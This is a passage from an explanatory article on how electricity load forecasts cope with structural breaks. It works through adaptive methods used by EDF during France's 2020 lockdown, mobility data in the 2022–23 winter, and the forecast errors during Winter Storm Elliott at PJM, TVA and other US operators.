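The differenced model does badly a week ahead because it extrapolates today's random movement for seven days. The no-change rule looks very good here partly because the invented series has no weekly cycle. On a real grid, the forecaster would have to copy the value from the same day of the previous week, so every forecast for the first week after a break would repeat a value from before the break.

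A gentler version of intercept correction adds the average of the last k errors to the forecast. The variance of the forecast error is then σ² × (1 + 1/k), so averaging four errors instead of one reduces the squared error from 0.72 to 0.45, but the correction takes four days to reach full strength.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TEFL*, apply a related idea to neural networks. They add a small second network that turns past forecast errors into a correction:

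forecast = f(past values) + g(past errors)

The errors of a seven-day forecast can't be fully observed until the seven days have passed, so the method uses the errors of the forecast made one full horizon earlier. This means that a week-ahead forecast gets a complete set of post-break errors only after a week. In a preprint, the developers report that in their own tests on ten datasets and five types of network, the mean absolute error fell by 5–10% on average, and by up to 19.5% in difficult cases such as abrupt changes. The second network learns from past data how strongly to react, so it may react wrongly to a shift much larger than any in its training data.

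### Smoothing and averaging

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

level(t) = level(t−1) + a × (y(t) − level(t−1))

Simple exponential smoothing uses its latest estimate of the level as the forecast. Each observation's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per day, where a is the smoothing parameter, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the break date. If load has independent daily noise and falls by 5 GW, the bias after k days is 5 × (1 − a)^k GW. With a = 0.3, the bias is 1.7 GW after three days and 0.4 GW after a week. With a = 0.1, it is still 2.4 GW after a week. However, a higher a makes the forecast react more to noise, which raises the squared error in stable times by 18% with a = 0.3 and 5% with a = 0.1.

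Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weights for different kinds of break. If the parameters change a little all the time, the weights should decline exponentially, so exponential smoothing is well suited to gradual drift. After a single jump, all observations from before it should share one weight and all observations since should share another. Boot and Pick show that this amounts to averaging the full-sample forecast and the post-break forecast, with a weight on the full sample of

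1 / (1 + z²)

where z is the size of the break in standard errors. For the five old and five new observations above, z is 0.79 when the shift is 1, which gives the full sample a weight of 62%. When the shift is 3, the weight is 15%.

Those weights require the date and size of the break. A forecaster who knows neither can average forecasts from windows of different lengths. The newest observations are in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so old data get less weight automatically. The squared errors of the estimated mean are:

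| Method | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five new observations only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All ten observations | 0.65 | 2.65 |
| Average of the windows from 5 to 10 observations | 0.57 | 1.27 |
| Best weights, if date and size are known | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Averaging is nearly as good as the best weights for the small shift. For the large shift, it is clearly worse than dropping the old data but avoids the worst outcome. The pattern is similar in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, where averaging over windows does best for the smaller change in the input's effect and falls behind for the larger one.

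A forecaster can also average different models. On the grid with 0.6 GW of noise, the average of the old model and the differenced model has half the old model's bias and a noise variance of 1.25σ². Its squared error is 0.70 when the old model's bias is 1 GW and 0.49 when it is 0.4 GW, both slightly lower than the error of the better single model. But if the lockdown cuts load by 10 GW, the old model's bias is 2 GW and the average's squared error is 1.45, about twice that of differencing alone.

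Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared a range of break models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that none was consistently best. A formal model of the break process was important for good forecasts in many cases, but simple rolling windows were enough in many others.

### Switching between known regimes

The methods so far learn the new regime from scratch. A Markov-switching model, which the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989, instead assumes that the series moves back and forth between a small number of regimes, each with its own parameters. The model estimates those parameters and the probabilities of moving between regimes. After every observation it updates the probability that each regime is in force, and its forecast is the average of the regimes' forecasts weighted by those updated probabilities.

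Suppose a model has two regimes, estimated from data that include an earlier lockdown: a normal one with a mean load of 50 GW and a low one with a mean of 45 GW. Both have noise of 2 GW, and on any day there is a 2% chance of switching. The model puts the chance that yesterday was normal at 100%. Today's load of 44 GW is about 79 times as likely under the low regime, which outweighs the low prior probability of a switch and raises the chance of the low regime to 62%. The forecast for tomorrow drops to 46.9 GW. If tomorrow's load is then 45 GW, the chance rises to 97% and the next forecast is 45.2 GW. The model adjusts almost completely in two days because it had already estimated the low level from the earlier lockdown, so only the regime probabilities had to change.

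This works only if the new regime resembles an old one, so the approach suits a second lockdown better than a first. If a harsher lockdown brings load down to 40 GW, the model soon assigns nearly all the probability to the 45 GW regime. It then keeps forecasting about 45 GW, which is 5 GW too high, until the forecaster refits it with a third regime. The transition probabilities are also hard to estimate, because a grid that has had one lockdown has switched only once in each direction.

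### One level shift, three forecasting methods

On real data, it is hard to tell how much of an error comes from a break, because nobody can observe the same series without it. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SynForecast* by generating artificial series in pairs. They created 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, then made a copy of each one that was identical until a single level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation. They repeated this five times and moved the shift to six different positions.

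Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive copies the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits several forms of exponential smoothing to the whole history and chooses one automatically. NHITS is a neural network, which here received only the latest 18 months as input. The score was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. Without a shift, the scores were 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS. The shift increased them by the following amounts:

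| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

In the Seasonal Naive column, the penalty rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of forecast months that are copied from before the shift. That number is 12 of 18 if the shift came six months before the forecast, and 17 of 18 if it came one month before. Once the shift is more than a year old, the forecast copies no months from before it and the penalty disappears.

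AutoETS is slightly less accurate even when the shift was six years back, probably because the jump in its training data affects how strongly it smooths. But it recovers quickly. With a shift six months before the forecast, its total error was 0.96, less than half that of either other method. NHITS was the most accurate method when there was no shift or the shift was years old, but its error nearly tripled with a shift six months back. The NHITS figure at 18 months is uncertain (standard error 0.23).

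With only one month of data after the shift, all three methods did badly. AutoETS could not distinguish a lasting change from a single odd month. When the shift came during the forecast period, the methods had no data on it, and accuracy fell by similar amounts.

Sprangers and colleagues work at Nixtla, which develops the SynForecast software, and they describe these results as expected. The experiment covers only one size of shift in artificial monthly data, and a network with a longer input window might behave differently. Even so, anyone who chose the network for its score without a shift would have chosen the method whose forecasts worsened most after a recent shift.

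### Modelling the cause

All these methods react to past load, so they can't help on the first day of a lockdown. A structural model, in the sense of one that represents the cause of the shift, can. On the invented grid it might be

load = 50 + 1 × (5 − temperature) − c × L

where L is 1 on lockdown days and 0 otherwise. When the government announces a lockdown for Monday, the forecaster sets L to 1 for Monday and the forecast falls at once. When the government announces the reopening, the forecaster sets it back to 0. An intercept correction would instead still be subtracting 5 GW on the first day after reopening, and a forecast that is 5 GW too low is the dangerous kind of error.

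The case for structural models is strongest when the forecaster knows the size of the effect. If a smelter with its own meter announces that it will close, the forecaster can subtract its consumption from that date. The effect of a first lockdown is much harder to forecast, because there is no earlier lockdown from which to estimate c. The forecaster may have to borrow a figure from another country or guess. If the guess is 8 GW and the true effect is 5 GW, the forecast is 3 GW too low, and that shortfall can cost more than the 5 GW surplus from leaving the forecast unadjusted.

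Forecasters who prefer simple robust rules also point out that the cause may be hard to predict. If a model uses the price of gas to forecast load, it needs a forecast of that price, which may also fail in a price crisis. A structural model helps only with breaks whose causes it includes. A no-change forecast adjusts in the same way to a lockdown, a price crisis or a factory closure, so the forecaster doesn't have to explain what happened.

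The forecaster can also combine the two approaches. Suppose the forecaster guesses that the lockdown will cut load by 3 GW, and it actually cuts load by 5 GW. On the first day, the structural forecast is 2 GW too high, instead of 5 GW too high without the guess. From the second day, an intercept correction can remove most of the remaining error. When the lockdown ends, the forecaster has to cancel that correction as well as set L back to 0. Otherwise the first forecast after reopening will be 2 GW too low.

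## French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

France's first Covid-19 lockdown began at midday on Tuesday 17 March 2020. Electricity demand dropped, and the load curve of an ordinary weekday soon looked like a Saturday's. EDF, the country's main electricity provider, forecasts load with a model whose mean absolute percentage error is usually around 1%. The error was around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude used this period to test a series of automatic corrections.

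### EDF's additive model

A generalised additive model, or GAM, forecasts load as a sum of separate effects:

load = level for the type of day + effect of yesterday's load + effect of last week's load + f(time of year) + g(temperature) + … + noise

Some effects in the model are linear. The effect of the previous day's load, for example, has a separate coefficient for each day of the week, because Monday follows a quiet Sunday and Tuesday follows a working day. Other effects, such as that of temperature on heating, are smooth curves. Each curve is a sum of short overlapping pieces (splines) with their own coefficients, and the fitting procedure penalises sharp bends. The model also includes heavily smoothed temperatures, which change slowly, like the temperature inside a building.

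Obst and colleagues fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to French data from January 2012 to August 2019. The models' mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 1.39% between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, and 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. As the algebra of a level shift implies, the forecasts stayed too high even though the models use recent load. Adding an ARIMA model, which here predicts the next error from earlier errors, reduced the first month's MAPE only to 4.28%.

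### Rescaling frozen effects

After a month of lockdown, each half-hour model has about 30 new observations, far too few to estimate all its curves again. Several of the repairs therefore freeze the shape of every effect and change only its size:

load = θ₀ + θ₁ × f₁ + … + θ₉ × f₉ + noise

Here f₁ to f₉ are the nine frozen effects, each standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one. The forecaster only has to update ten numbers, θ₀ to θ₉.

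The simplest way to update the θ values is exponential forgetting. Every day the forecaster chooses the values that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors on all past days, where the error from k days ago has weight e^(−μk). If μ is 0.01, a day from ten weeks ago counts about half as much as today. Obst and colleagues chose μ by testing on the last year of the training data. That year contained no lockdown, so the chosen μ suited ordinary drift, and the first month's MAPE was still 3.94%.

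A Kalman filter also updates the θ values daily, but it keeps track of how uncertain each one is. It assumes that the values drift a little from day to day, with a variance of Q. P is the variance of the current estimates, a matrix with one row for each θ, and σ² is the variance of the noise in load. Once the day's load is known, the filter computes

new θ = old θ + gain × (actual load − forecast)

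gain = P f / (fᵀ P f + σ²)

where f is the list of effects for that day, starting with a 1 for θ₀. If the estimates are very uncertain compared with the noise, the gain is large and one day's error moves them a long way. The filter then lowers P, because it has one more observation, and adds Q for the next day's drift.

With Q at zero, the filter treats the θ values as constant and gives a day in lockdown no more weight than any of the roughly 3,000 days before it. The error of this static filter was 4.81%, hardly better than the original model's. For the dynamic version, Obst and colleagues looked for the ten drift variances that best explained the training data. There were about 8 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so they changed one value at a time and kept whichever change helped most. The dynamic filter's error was 3.66%, but its drift variances also came from years without a lockdown.

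The next repair increases Q once, at the start of the lockdown, to add a large variance to every θ, and then returns Q to its usual value. This leaves the next forecast unchanged because it alters only the uncertainty, but the filter then adjusts θ much more strongly in response to the next errors.

To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose the invented grid's frozen model has only a level of 50 GW and a heating effect multiplied by a factor of 4 GW. On a fairly cold day the heating effect is 0.5, so the forecast is 50 + 4 × 0.5 = 52 GW. A lockdown has cut the level by 5 GW, so load is 47 GW and the error is −5 GW. The noise variance is 1, and the estimates of the level and the heating factor each have a variance of 0.04. Then fᵀPf is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.05, and the gains are 0.04 / 1.05 = 0.038 for the level and 0.02 / 1.05 = 0.019 for heating. If the forecaster has added a jump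 of 1 to both variances, fᵀPf rises to 1.30 and the gains are 1.04 / 2.30 = 0.45 and 0.52 / 2.30 = 0.23.

| | Before the update | After, without a jump | After, with a jump | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 50 GW | 49.81 GW | 47.74 GW | 45 GW |
| Heating factor | 4 GW | 3.90 GW | 2.87 GW | 4 GW |
| Forecast for the same weather | 52 GW | 51.76 GW | 49.17 GW | 47 GW |

With the jump, one observation removes 57% of the error instead of 5%. The same update also lowers the heating factor, although heating behaviour has not changed, because low demand on a single day could reflect a fall in either the level or the response to cold. Separating the two requires data from days with different temperatures.

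Adding the jump cut the first month's MAPE from 4.81% to 2.79% for the static filter and from 3.66% to 2.73% for the dynamic one. With the jump included, allowing for daily drift made almost no difference.

### Fine-tuning and a week's warning from Italy

Fine-tuning adjusts every coefficient in the model, so it can change the shape of a curve or the balance between Mondays and Saturdays within one effect, which rescaling can't. It starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the new data. Stopping after so few steps keeps the coefficients close to their old values, which limits how much they can fit the noise in a few days of lockdown data.

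In practice, only the coefficients on past load moved noticeably. The coefficient linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell sharply, since Monday no longer brought the usual return to work. The one linking Saturday's load to Friday's rose, because Friday was now almost as quiet as Saturday. The lockdown therefore changed the relation between one day's load and the next, as well as the level of load. Fine-tuning gave a MAPE of 2.78% in the first month, close to that of the Kalman filter with a jump.

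Both methods need French lockdown data, so neither helps on the first day. Italy had locked down earlier, on 9 March, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to estimate the effect in advance. They built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on data from 28 February to 15 March, and recorded the change in each coefficient. They then multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian annual consumption and added them to the French model's coefficients. They left the time-of-year coefficients unchanged because seasonal patterns differ between countries.

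On 16 and 17 March, the model with the Italian changes had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unrepaired model and 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a jump. Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the model with the Italian changes was less accurate than the unrepaired model, with a MAPE of 6.09% against 3.12%. The problem disappeared when Obst and colleagues also fine-tuned it on incoming French data.

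### Weighting twelve forecasts

By this point there were eleven forecasts, and the best one changed from week to week. Obst and colleagues added a twelfth, in which the original model treats every day as a Saturday. They combined all twelve in a weighted average and updated the weights as new data came in. These weights can change within days, unlike the fixed weights in the previous section.

The algorithm raises the weight of a forecast that would have improved the combination, even if that forecast is poor on its own. This mattered for the Saturday forecast, which had a MAPE of 6.09% in the first month. A rule that scored each forecast on its own error would soon have dropped it. Suppose the combined forecast was 53 GW, the Saturday forecast 47 GW and the actual load 50 GW. Both forecasts were off by 3 GW, but more weight on the Saturday forecast would have brought the combination closer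 to 50 GW, so the algorithm would raise its weight. In March 2020 most of the other forecasts were too high and the Saturday forecast was too low, so their errors partly cancelled.

### Results for the three periods

The MAPE of each method was as follows. A dash means that the method only exists once a lockdown has begun.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
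| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA alone | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Additive model (GAM) | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with ARIMA | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman, static | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman, static with jump | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman, dynamic | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman, dynamic with jump | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
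| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Transfer, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the full combination removed about two-thirds of the increase in error, with a root mean squared error of 1,636 MW against 2,961 MW for the unrepaired model. The error was still twice its pre-pandemic level that month, so Obst and colleagues' description of the accuracy as close to that before the pandemic is fair only for the period from mid-April. In a talk on the same work, *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdowns in France*, Goude, Obst and colleagues (2021) report that the combination's advantage over the Kalman and fine-tuned forecasts was statistically significant.

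Some of this success depended on hindsight. The researchers gave the filter the date of the break. They chose 16 March, the day before the order took effect, because consumption had already changed by then. A forecaster working that weekend could hardly have known that it would. The researchers also added the Saturday forecast after seeing the lockdown load curves. Without it, the combination had an error of 3.01% in the first month, worse than the better single methods. A live forecaster would probably have noticed the resemblance to Saturdays too, but only after some days.

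The study also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts so that others could reproduce it with open data. This keeps the comparison between methods fair but makes all the errors smaller than they would be in operation. The comparison also omits the forecasts that EDF's experts corrected by hand, so it doesn't show how much the automatic repairs would have improved on what EDF actually did.

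### A competition on post-lockdown demand

The post-Covid forecasting competition on IEEE DataPort, the data platform of the engineers' association IEEE, removed some of these advantages. Each morning, entrants received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast the load for every hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The location was undisclosed, and its average load was 1.1 GW, about what a million people use. The organisers scored entries by their average absolute error from 18 January to 16 February 2021 and allowed no outside data. De Vilmarest and Goude won, and they describe their entry in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021).

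The demand forecasts had to rely on real weather forecasts, which were poor. The temperature forecast was off by 3.0 °C on average in 2020, whereas reusing the latest available temperature for the same hour gave an average error of 2.1 °C. A statistical correction based on recent forecast errors reduced the average error to 1.7 °C.

For load, they started from several ordinary models and adapted most of them with Kalman filters. One was a small neural network with two hidden layers. They froze every layer except the last, which outputs a weighted sum, and used the filter to update its weights in the same way as the θ values of the additive model. They also corrected each forecast using the errors of the last 24 available hours. For the neural network without a filter, this correction reduced the average error in the 2021 test period by 57%.

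Some of the filters again included a jump at a date the researchers supplied, here 1 March 2020. De Vilmarest and Goude also used Viking, a method that doesn't need a date. It lets the noise variance and the drift variance change over time and estimates them along with the θ values, so a run of large errors can raise the drift variance. The final forecast was again a weighted combination. It included deliberately high and low forecasts taken from the filters' probability distributions, which can offset a shared bias as the Saturday forecast did.

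The win is good evidence that these methods work with real weather forecasts and a daily deadline. It is weaker evidence that they handle breaks, because the test began ten months after demand fell, when the filters had plenty of data from the new regime. The published results also come from a version of Viking that its developers improved after the competition.

### Frozen and updated neural networks

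EDF's model is fairly simple, so its failure doesn't show whether a deep neural network would have done better. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas et al., 2023) tested three types on Portugal's national load, forecast a day ahead in 15-minute steps without weather data. The models were trained on data from 2009 to 2017. On 2019 data, the best version of each type had a MAPE of 2.00% for N-BEATS, 2.09% for an LSTM and 2.24% for a temporal convolutional network (TCN), compared with 3.33% for a simple method based on similar sequences of past days.

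They then retrained the three networks on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2020. The networks received the latest load every day, but their coefficients stayed fixed. Errors rose markedly in spring and summer, most for N-BEATS and the LSTM and much less for the TCN. The researchers suggest that the TCN depended less on the old data because it had fitted them less closely, but this is only a guess, since the test covered one country and one network of each type. Still, as in the SynForecast experiment, the most accurate network in the normal year was among those that lost the most accuracy after the shift.

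*Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared networks frozen after training with networks that kept learning, using hourly data from 13 groups of buildings in central Melbourne, which had two long lockdowns in 2020. Every model trained on the first three months of data. The networks that kept learning then made one small adjustment after each new observation, a method called online learning. A network that learns this way can lose the patterns it learned from normal times, which becomes a problem once the lockdown ends. Continual-learning methods are designed to prevent this, and the study used one called FSNet.

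For the group of buildings with the fullest published results, whose average load was 160 kWh per hour, the mean absolute errors in kWh were:

| Model | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Between lockdowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees), frozen | 19.1 | 188.6 | 231.5 |
| N-BEATS, frozen | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 |
| Copy of the same hour last week | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 |
| N-BEATS, online learning | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
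| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

Both frozen models were far better than copying last week's load before the lockdown, but worse than copying it during the lockdown, when XGBoost's error exceeded the buildings' average load. FSNet was the best method for 12 of the 13 groups.

The contrast probably overstates the benefit of continuous updating, because the frozen models for these buildings were trained on data from early 2018 and were two years old when the lockdown came. Most operators would have refitted them by then. Prabowo and colleagues also report that lockdowns were easier to forecast than normal times if the model kept learning. This is partly because load varied less, but they measured errors in kWh, and such errors tend to shrink when buildings use less electricity.

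### Mobility data and the winter of 2022–23

All the methods so far infer the change in behaviour from load itself, but data on where people are can show part of why load changed. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) notes that mobility indices from Google, Apple and the data company SafeGraph were strongly correlated with the fall in US load during the pandemic. Such data may still not improve a forecast, because recent load already contains much of the same information. When Goude and colleagues added French road traffic to their model, its error during lockdown fell by only 1%, and traffic had no consistent effect afterwards.

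In Melbourne, Prabowo and colleagues tried adding counts from 42 pedestrian counters as an extra input. The best model used the counts for 5 of the 13 groups of buildings, where they usually reduced the error by 3% to 23%. The researchers warn that extra inputs can lead to overfitting. A building manager would also have had to decide whether to include the counts before seeing these results.

The strongest evidence for mobility data comes from a second fall in French demand, in the winter of 2022–23. Energy prices were very high, many nuclear plants were offline and the government was asking people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at EDF and the phone company Orange, measured the drop with an additive model fitted to 2014–2017. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6%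 below the level expected from temperature and the calendar. A search for shifts in the mean between 2018 and 2023 found the two largest on 15 March 2020 and 10 October 2022. The 2022 drop was more gradual, taking about five weeks, but it lasted much longer than the one in 2020.

The researchers then forecast load a day ahead, with and without an index of how many people were at work, which they built from activity on Orange's mobile network. The MAPE over a test period that ended in February 2023 was:

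| Method | Without the work index | With the work index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the previous day | 5.5% | – |
| Additive model (GAM) | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kalman, static | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Kalman, dynamic | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Viking | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Weighted combination | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The dynamic filter nearly halved the error of the additive model, and Viking did about as well while also estimating its own variances. Neither relied on a jump at a known date, which had been very important in March 2020. The slower start probably helped, because a filter with ordinary drift can follow a change that takes five weeks. Adding the work index to the unadapted model reduced the error much less. Adding it to an adaptive method reduced the error by about a further tenth. Doumèche and colleagues caution that they can't yet separate the effect of remote working from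 that of economic growth or employment.

Mobility data also carry a practical risk for the operator because the supplier can stop providing them. Google stopped updating its Covid-19 mobility reports in mid-October 2022, within days of French demand reaching its new low level, so a model that relied on them would have lost that input.

EDF's researchers have kept developing the adaptive methods, and de Vilmarest released Viking as a free software package in 2022, according to *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023). It is less clear how much EDF or any grid operator now relies on these methods for daily scheduling. The additive model was already EDF's main forecasting tool in 2020, and a filter that rescales its effects would be a small addition. But EDF's experts would still have to decide when an event is serious enough to declare a break, unless they trust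 a method such as Viking to adjust by itself.

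## Winter Storm Elliott and conditions outside the training range

When Winter Storm Elliott crossed the United States just before Christmas 2022, electricity demand exceeded grid forecasts, whereas EDF's forecasts in March 2020 had been too high. Underestimating demand is the dangerous kind of error. The worst of the storm lasted two days, which was too short to collect new data and refit a model. The main problem was covariate shift, because temperatures moved outside the range in the training data.

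### PJM's forecasts for 23 and 24 December

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how it forecasts load. PJM first combines three commercial weather forecasts, giving more weight to those that have performed better. Several models trained on three years of data then each produce a load forecast, and PJM takes a weighted average of these forecasts. Finally, staff adjust the result for known weaknesses of the models, especially around holidays.

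The forecasts and actual peaks were:

| | 23 December | 24 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier forecast of the peak | 124,600 MW | 124,000 MW |
| Final forecast | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Shortfall of the final forecast | 9,042 MW | 9,390 MW |
| Shortfall as a share of actual load | 6.6% | 7.2% |

The staff's adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December but worsened the one for 24 December. On 22 December they raised the forecast for the next day, which cut its error from 8.4% to 6.6%. When they prepared the forecast for 24 December, load on the 23rd was running below what they had predicted. They attributed this to the holiday and expected it to continue, but the cold front was still moving in, and by evening load was far above the forecast. Their final forecast for the 24th was 2.3 GW below their preliminary figure, which would have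 been only 5.4% too low. An intercept correction can fail in the same way, because it assumes that the latest error will persist.

PJM says in its summary that the forecasts for both days were about 8% below the actual peaks, but the figures in the table give smaller errors. Dividing the shortfalls by the forecasts instead of the actual loads gives 7.1% and 7.7%, and only the second rounds to 8%. A PJM spokesperson quoted by S&P Global (2023) gave errors of 8% and 9% and a peak of roughly 140,500 MW on 23 December, but that peak would make the first error 9.6%.

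The spokesperson's percentages match two earlier forecasts. The 124,600 MW forecast was 8.4% too low. Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance lists a forecast made early on 23 December that was 8.62% too low for 8 a.m. the next day. PJM may have calculated its percentages before the last adjustments, but this is a guess. The errors of 6.6% and 7.2% are safer to use because they follow directly from the published peaks.

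PJM's forecast errors during the storm were several times their usual size. *System Operations Report* (Schwarz, 2023) gives PJM's average error at the daily peak for December 2022 as 2.20%. That average includes the two storm days, so the other 29 days must have averaged about 1.9%. A reader who saw only the monthly average would not notice the large errors during the storm.

### Why PJM's models were too low

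PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. PJM reports that this period contained no cold as severe as Elliott's, and that the storm also brought strong winds, snow and one of the largest one-day temperature drops on record. According to S&P Global, the temperature in some areas fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, compared with a previous PJM record of 22 degrees in 2014.

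Choosing a three-year window involves the trade-off that Pesaran and Timmermann studied. A short window helps a model follow gradual changes such as new rooftop solar panels and data centres, but it may exclude the only relevant data a forecaster has on rare weather. This one left out the cold spells of 2014 and 2018, which would have been among the most useful data for Elliott.

The date also made demand harder to forecast. Demand usually falls around Christmas as schools and businesses close, and 24 December had not fallen on a Saturday since 2016. PJM's holiday forecasts had tended to be too high, so its staff had changed their procedures to lower them. That change was based on ordinary holidays, and the models had no example of a holiday in extreme cold. Load on the night of 24 December never fell below the highest Christmas Eve peak of the previous decade.

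A lasting shift in the relation between temperature and load could have produced a similar error. If many households had switched from gas to electric heating, for example, each degree of cold would now add more load. PJM checked national heating statistics and found no change large enough to explain the error. A gradual shift is therefore less likely to be the main cause, although the statistics do not show how people used their heaters during the storm.

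### Errors at other operators

Most other operators also forecast too little. S&P Global collected errors at the peak and the reasons the operators gave, and TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* gives figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company:

| Operator | Error at the peak | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | 9% too low | Little past data on extreme wind chill |
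| ERCOT (Texas), 22 December | 8% too low | Holiday effect counted twice; colder and faster than weather models forecast |
| TVA, 23 December | 6.8% too low | Rapid fall in temperature, wind |
| PJM, 23 December | 6.6% too low | Cold outside the training data, holiday |
| MISO (Midwest and South), 23 December | 5.5% too low | No December day in its data with similar temperatures |
| ISO New England | Close to zero | Less electric heating; temperatures less unusual |

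The New England result fits the explanation that missing training data caused the forecast errors, since the weather there was closer to what the region's models were trained on. But homes there also rely less on electric heating, which would have kept the error small anyway.

ERCOT's error also had a more ordinary cause. ERCOT had upgraded its main forecasting system on 6 December, and the new version subtracted the effect of the holidays twice. ERCOT noticed this before the storm and switched to a backup, which used only one provider's weather forecast. Itron, which supplies the main system, denies that its software was at fault.

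FERC investigated the storm with NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. MRO (2023), the regional reliability organisation for the Midwest, summarises their final report. Forecasts for 23 and 24 December in the affected area had an average error of just under 10%. This is higher than most of the figures in the table, perhaps because the average includes forecasts made several days ahead. FERC and NERC attribute the errors to inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in consumer behaviour, and a lack of past data on extreme cold during a holiday weekend.

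These causes need different fixes. If the weather forecast was wrong, a better load model would not have helped much. If people behaved differently, the model needed newer data, but if the cold was outside the range of its training data, older data might have helped. A forecaster can separate the first cause from the other two with a backcast, which reruns the load model using the weather that actually occurred. Suppose the forecast was 127 GW, the backcast was 131 GW and actual load was 136 GW. Then 4 GW of the error came from the weather forecast and 5 GW from the load model. In training slides for its members, PJM (2023) lists backcasts among its routine tools.

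In Recommendation 9, the investigation calls for operators to improve their short-term forecasts for extreme cold by applying the lessons of Elliott and sharing good practice. Recommendation 8 covers how they prepare when a forecast indicates a shortage of generating capacity.

### Did the forecasts cause the blackouts?

Operators in the south-east disconnected more than 5,000 MW of load in total, at different times, according to FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023). TVA cut up to 3,000 MW over a total of nearly eight hours. Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas cut a combined total of more than 1,900 MW over about three hours. One way to judge how far forecasting was responsible is to consider what would have happened with an accurate forecast and the same power stations.

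PJM did not disconnect any customers, although its forecast was almost as far off as TVA's. For 24 December, it had forecast a peak of about 122 GW and expected to have 155.7 GW of generation available. With that generation, the actual peak of 131 GW would have left a margin of nearly 25 GW. The forecast error used up a little over a quarter of the planned margin, and power station failures used up most of the rest.

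At the worst point, about 47 GW of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable. Some of those plants had been out of service before PJM drew up its plan, so the 47 GW can't simply be subtracted from the 155.7 GW. The failure rate was 24%, compared with the 5% to 10% PJM expected in bitter cold. PJM had an hour's notice or less for 92% of the failures. Customers who had agreed to cut their use on request delivered only about 2.4 GW of an expected 7.4 GW that morning. PJM had to order emergency output, cut exports and ask the public to save electricity.

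TVA's forecast for 23 December implied that it would need about 90% of its available power. TVA raised this to 97% as the temperature fell overnight. It could have met the higher demand if its plants had kept running, though with very little to spare. Instead it lost about 20% of its supply, mostly because instruments froze. At 4:30 a.m. demand was nearly 1.5 GW above the forecast, and by 9 a.m. TVA had lost 6.7 GW of generation. It ordered the first power cuts half an hour later.

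TVA anticipated the demand on 24 December. It expected to need 6% more power than it had and bought another 20% from neighbouring systems. Those neighbours then stopped the deliveries because of their own emergencies, so TVA ordered cuts again. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) similarly attributes the rolling blackouts at LG&E/KU, two jointly run Kentucky utilities, to missing generation and curtailed imports.

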